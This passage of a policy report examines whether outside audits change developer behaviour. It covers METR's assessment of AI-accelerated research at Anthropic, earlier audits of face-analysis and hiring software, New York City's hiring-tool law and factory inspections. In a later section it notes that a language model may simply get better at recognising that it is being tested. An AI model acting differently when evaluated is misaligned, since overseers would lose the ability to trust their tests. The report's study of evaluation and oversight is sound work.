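The estimate could be too high, for example if the acceleration was confined to tasks that a computer can grade, or if Anthropic understated its earlier progress, making the recent gains look larger. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

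The finding matters under Anthropic's own rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
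- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

In a filing for its stock market listing that same week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. The case for her view is strong but not conclusive, because METR's central estimate is close to the threshold and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3 times. METR also measured the increase against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the policy's intended baseline.

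Cotra also works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Suppose that better methods contribute a to the yearly rate of progress and growth in training compute contributes c. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, the contribution from better methods must rise to

2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

which is 2 + c/a times its old level. If c is between half of a and equal to a, that comes to 2.5 to 3 times, which matches Cotra's estimate. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

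Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power doesn't grow any faster, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Each further improvement is harder to find, so Cotra's final guess is about 10 times. That is close to the 12 times in Anthropic's informal staff polls, which METR largely discounted. But the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, and most of the evidence that might have tested them is in the redacted part of METR's report.

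### What happened next

Some of the events that people might connect with METR's report happened before it came out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR begins work at Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors it may soon meet its threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its report |
| 10 November | The AI Futures Project shortens its forecasts |
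| 27 November | The chair of a British parliamentary committee writes to Anthropic about the report |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay in training the next model |
| 4 December | Anthropic replies to the committee |

The link between evaluators' findings and what people do with them is clearest for forecasters. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, relied explicitly on METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution to progress at Anthropic was running five months ahead of that scenario. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, gave a 50 per cent chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues now all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate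 slowdown.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, changed his views only slightly, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months. He was more surprised that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He points out that six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Forecasters who had doubted the company's own account probably found METR's report more persuasive because an outsider had written it.

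NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some people in the field responded to METR's report by calling for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that its members should want to see the full report.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic what justified the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. The letter does not mention the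 threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

That exchange resulted from the audit, since Byrne was asking about METR's report by name. It also shows how little a question can achieve without the power to compel an answer. A month after publication, Anthropic had publicly said that it broadly agreed with the conclusions, but the committee still could not see the evidence behind them.

It is much less clear whether METR's work changed what Anthropic does. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. White's letter describes the company's recent voluntary steps as progress towards the principles in that essay and does not credit METR for them.

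Amodei called for a slowdown in September, while METR was still working, so the report's publication in November can't have caused that call. Conversations with METR might have influenced him, or he and METR might have reacted separately to the same internal figures. Anthropic told investors about the threshold in the same week that METR's report came out, and it would have read the report beforehand to redact it, so the dates don't show who influenced whom.

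Under the Belfer researchers' rules, the training delay would probably not count as a response to METR, because Anthropic didn't credit METR's findings. That coding would be reasonable, but neither the lack of credit nor the fact that the delay came after the findings shows whether METR influenced it.

### How to measure an audit's effect

An audit's effect on a company is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the audit. Nobody can directly observe what it would have done, but better records would rule out many of the other explanations for what it did.

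| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The company fixed the fault without saying so | The evaluator repeats the test on a later version and the fault is gone, and the company's records show a deliberate change |
| The finding needed no fix | An independent expert judges the risk tolerable before learning how the company responded |
| A fix was already on its way | Dated internal records show that staff knew of the fault and had scheduled the work before the evaluator reported it |
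| The finding caused the fix | Work began after the report arrived, and staff cite the report as the reason |
| The company ignored the finding | The fault persists, and the company has given no reason for leaving it |

An evaluator could run the first check without the company's help if the fault was in a public model. The evaluator would have to vary the test, since a company might train its model to pass the exact version in the report. The internal records are harder to get, but they contain few trade secrets. An embedded evaluator could read them on site and publish only the dates.

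The written responses that GovAI wants companies to publish would also help, especially if companies had to respond by a deadline and explain any refusal. GovAI argues that readers of a detailed report can better judge whether a company's proposed actions address the problem. With only a short summary, readers might mistake a weak response for an adequate one.

Researchers could test experimentally whether reporting minor faults leads developers to fix them. Suppose an evaluator finds 100 minor faults, reports a random 50 to the developer at once and withholds the rest for 60 days. If the developer has fixed 30 of the reported faults and 10 of the others by then, reporting raised the repair rate by an estimated 40 percentage points, and about 20 of the 30 repairs were due to the evaluator. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 22 to 58 points, which is wide but excludes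 zero.

The experiment would have to exclude anything dangerous, so it would provide little evidence about the findings that matter most. A single improvement to the model might also fix faults in both groups, which would make the evaluator look less influential than it was. In the Gujarat trial, researchers could measure what came out of the factories' chimneys and drains. The best equivalent for AI is to keep testing the models and the company's safeguards after the report comes out.

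Even a complete record of how developers respond to findings would miss the faults they fix because they expect an audit. Larch's engineers, for example, might fix the false reports before the auditor arrives. No evaluator would report that fault, so a study that starts from published findings would not count the fix as an effect of the audit. To detect such effects, researchers would have to compare developers that expect an audit with similar ones that don't, and there are too few frontier developers to do that with much confidence.

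## What earlier audits of algorithms changed

There are only a few frontier developers, and most outside audits of them are recent. Researchers have been auditing simpler software, such as face-analysis programs and hiring tools, for longer, and in a few cases someone later checked what had changed.

### Naming companies in public

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii sold the programs to software developers, so Buolamwini and Gebru could use them as any customer would, without the companies' help.

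*Gender Shades* tested three programs on a new set of photographs of members of parliament, which contained 1,270 faces according to the project's MIT Media Lab page. Nearly half the faces were dark-skinned. Common test sets were up to 94.6 per cent light-skinned, so a program could score well on them and still fail often on dark faces. The three programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

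In December 2017 the auditors sent the three companies a version of the paper without company names. They named the companies publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. In the table below, the gap is the difference between a program's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 (per cent) | Overall error, August 2018 (per cent) | Gap, May 2017 (points) | Gap, August 2018 (points) |
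|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in the paper released new versions within about 190 days of receiving it. In August 2018, the two companies it had not named had gaps similar to those the named companies had a year earlier.

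This suggests the audit caused the improvement but doesn't prove it. Nobody had run the test on Amazon's or Kairos's program in 2017, so those two may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random, and they added Amazon after learning that police used its software. Image recognition was improving quickly in those years anyway. But IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions. The largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, although that group also had the most room for improvement.

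Raji and Buolamwini think it mattered that the audit named several competitors at once, since a company that did nothing would look worse as soon as a rival improved. It also mattered that they repeated the test themselves. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99 per cent confidence.

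The repairs were narrow. In 2019, a US government study tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. IBM also tried to fix its data problem by collecting photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

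The products later changed for other reasons too. Campaigners and shareholders used the audit to press Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. The protests were the immediate cause, but the audit had given critics figures to quote. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender-guessing feature. Its program had been wrong on only about one face in 200 in the 2018 retest, so accuracy was no longer the main objection. People had come to doubt that software should guess gender at all, which a test of error rates could not settle.

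### Audits by invitation

In 2020 two companies that sell hiring software invited outsiders to check it for bias. Both audits relied on the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American regulators use to spot possible discrimination. It compares the rates at which groups pass a selection test:

impact ratio = pass rate of the lowest-scoring group / pass rate of the highest-scoring group

If 75 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.93. A ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem.

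HireVue's software scores recorded job interviews. In 2019 AI researchers called its face-analysis methods "digital snake oil", and the campaign group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, as EPIC's *In re HireVue* describes. According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), the company sought outside reviews partly to build trust.

HireVue hired ORCAA, a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the software's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the assessments HireVue builds for particular employers. ORCAA checked whether the scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychological tests would have given, but not whether high scorers went on to do the job well. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*,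 ORCAA worked from documents and conversations and did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models.

ORCAA wrote that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the case "a representative use case" and quoted the finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The choice of case did not necessarily flatter the company, because ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a difficult one. But a customer who read only the press release would have thought the result applied much more widely than it did.

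The audit did lead to some changes. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the algorithm score those answers, and the difference in rates disappeared. ORCAA's report doesn't show whether the candidates were better off with the algorithm than with a human. ORCAA also took HireVue's word that the changes were in place.

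The best-known change, HireVue's removal of face analysis, did not result from ORCAA's audit. HireVue says it removed the feature from new assessments early in 2020 because analysing candidates' words had made it unnecessary. ORCAA began work that April. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) mentions both in its headline, so readers could easily credit the auditor with the change.

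The other company, pymetrics, ranks applicants by how they play twelve short psychological games. It claimed that it never released a model that broke the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how a team from Northeastern University checked this claim by asking five questions:

- Did the code apply the rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
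- Could a client get a biased model past the check by supplying manipulated data?
- Could an employee release a biased model by mistake or on purpose?
- Did the way pymetrics filled in missing data distort the result?

The audit team got the source code, internal documents and the full data from one client's project, and didn't tell pymetrics which tests it would run. The team could not get a biased model past the bias check, but it found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from uploading a model without running the check. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the team considered reasonable.

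The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or look at combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games identify good workers, and passing the four-fifths rule does not show this, because software that picked applicants at random would normally pass too.

The auditors' terms were better than most AI evaluators get today. Pymetrics paid the university in full before seeing the findings. The auditors could publish anything except source code, data and internal manuals, but first had to give the company 30 days to fix any problems. Wilson has put the contract and budget online in *Algorithm Audits*. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, but the auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results.

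The pymetrics paper records no change to the product as a result of the audit. Wilson and colleagues say the audit succeeded largely because pymetrics had already adopted and documented practices that an outsider could check. Companies like that are also the most likely to invite an auditor, so audits by invitation will tend to miss the companies that most need auditing.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

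New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year. Employers must also post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

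The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

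The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market break that rule. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because one audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to break the rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the researchers don't know why.

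Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result. The law requires them to publish the figures but doesn't require the tool to be fair, and bad figures could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A lawsuit could cost much more, and the employer is unlikely to be fined if the city doesn't learn of the violation.

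One employer told the researchers that the law had led it to stop using such tools for jobs in New York. But Wright and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, because employers do not have to report to any central register and nobody knows how many of them use the tools.

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits government bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. That department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' audits, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

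All 32 companies had already published audits, so even this review provided no evidence about employers that had not. The city could look for those employers itself. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the comptroller found proactive enforcement to be allowed but rarely used. Wright and colleagues, however, wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The city fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints.

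That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect the department to be more aggressive under its new commissioner, who has more money and staff. It is too early to say whether hiring tools will be a priority.

### Factory inspections

Western clothing and electronics brands have paid for audits of their suppliers' factories since the 1990s, so far more evidence exists about these audits than about audits of software, and much of it is discouraging. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, studied more than 800 of Nike's suppliers and found that monitoring alone achieved little. Conditions improved much more where Nike also helped factories with the causes of long hours, such as poor scheduling. In 2012, a factory in Karachi received a certificate for good working conditions a few weeks before a fire there killed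 more than 250 people.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less training, and when the factory rather than the brand paid for the audit. The finding on payment fits the Gujarat trial. The finding on repeat visits raises a concern about embedded evaluators, who are useful partly because they know a company well. If the evaluating organisation stayed on but rotated its staff, it would keep some of that knowledge.

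The clearest evidence on the effect of publishing audit results comes from Cambodia. A programme run by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, inspected the country's garment factories and published the results under each factory's name. It stopped naming factories in 2006. Economists who studied the change found that factories mostly kept their earlier improvements but improved more slowly afterwards. The programme started naming factories again in 2014, and *Lights On* (Robertson, 2020) found that compliance rose.

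Laura Boudreau's experiment in Bangladesh tested the effect of enforcing a workplace safety law. She worked with a group of 29 clothing brands and retailers, formed after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees did little. The study covered 84 factories, and the brands began enforcing the law in a randomly chosen subset. Those factories complied more and became slightly safer. The brands had no legal authority over the factories, but they could take their orders elsewhere.

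### How much of this exists for frontier AI

Audits had more effect in these cases when they named the company, compared it with its rivals, led to a second test or were backed by someone who could penalize it. No case fully met all four conditions. *Gender Shades* had no enforcer behind it, and the body responsible for enforcing New York's law hardly did so.

Auditors of frontier AI make a fair amount of their findings public. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce publish findings that name the developer, and anyone can test a released model and report the results. The public record has gaps where evidence is redacted and, at OpenAI, where findings concern internal models.

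Comparison between AI companies is much weaker. Public benchmarks rank models on what they can do, but the deeper audits can't be compared this way. METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI cover different questions under different terms, so readers can't tell from them which company is safer. METR's report on AI agents inside four companies came closer because METR asked all four the same broad questions. Evaluators could build on it by agreeing on a few tests to run at every developer they audit, even if they spend the rest of their time on whatever looks most worrying.

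Follow-up tests are possible, but harder than they were for face analysis. A language model that misbehaves less on the second test may only have become better at recognising that it is being tested, which a program that classifies photographs can't do. Evaluators also need the company's permission to retest an internal system or an unreleased safeguard, as the British AI Security Institute found with GPT-5.5. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic should make retesting easier there.

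The European Commission has strong enforcement powers but had not gone beyond requests for information by early December. New York's experience shows that such powers achieve little if officials wait for complaints. An AI company's largest customers could act sooner. A bank or a government department could refuse to buy from a developer that had not let auditors retest a serious fault, much as the brands did with factories in Bangladesh. So far, most large customers seem to choose models on ability and price.

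How much a company must give up to fix a problem also matters. IBM, Megvii and Microsoft responded to the audit by making their programs both fairer and more accurate, which their customers wanted anyway. Blocking a newly discovered jailbreak is a similar repair, and companies will probably keep doing it without much pressure. A developer would give up far more by holding back a finished model or slowing down research, and no company gave up anything comparable because of one of these audits alone. IBM left the face-recognition market only after two more years of campaigning and a national protest movement.
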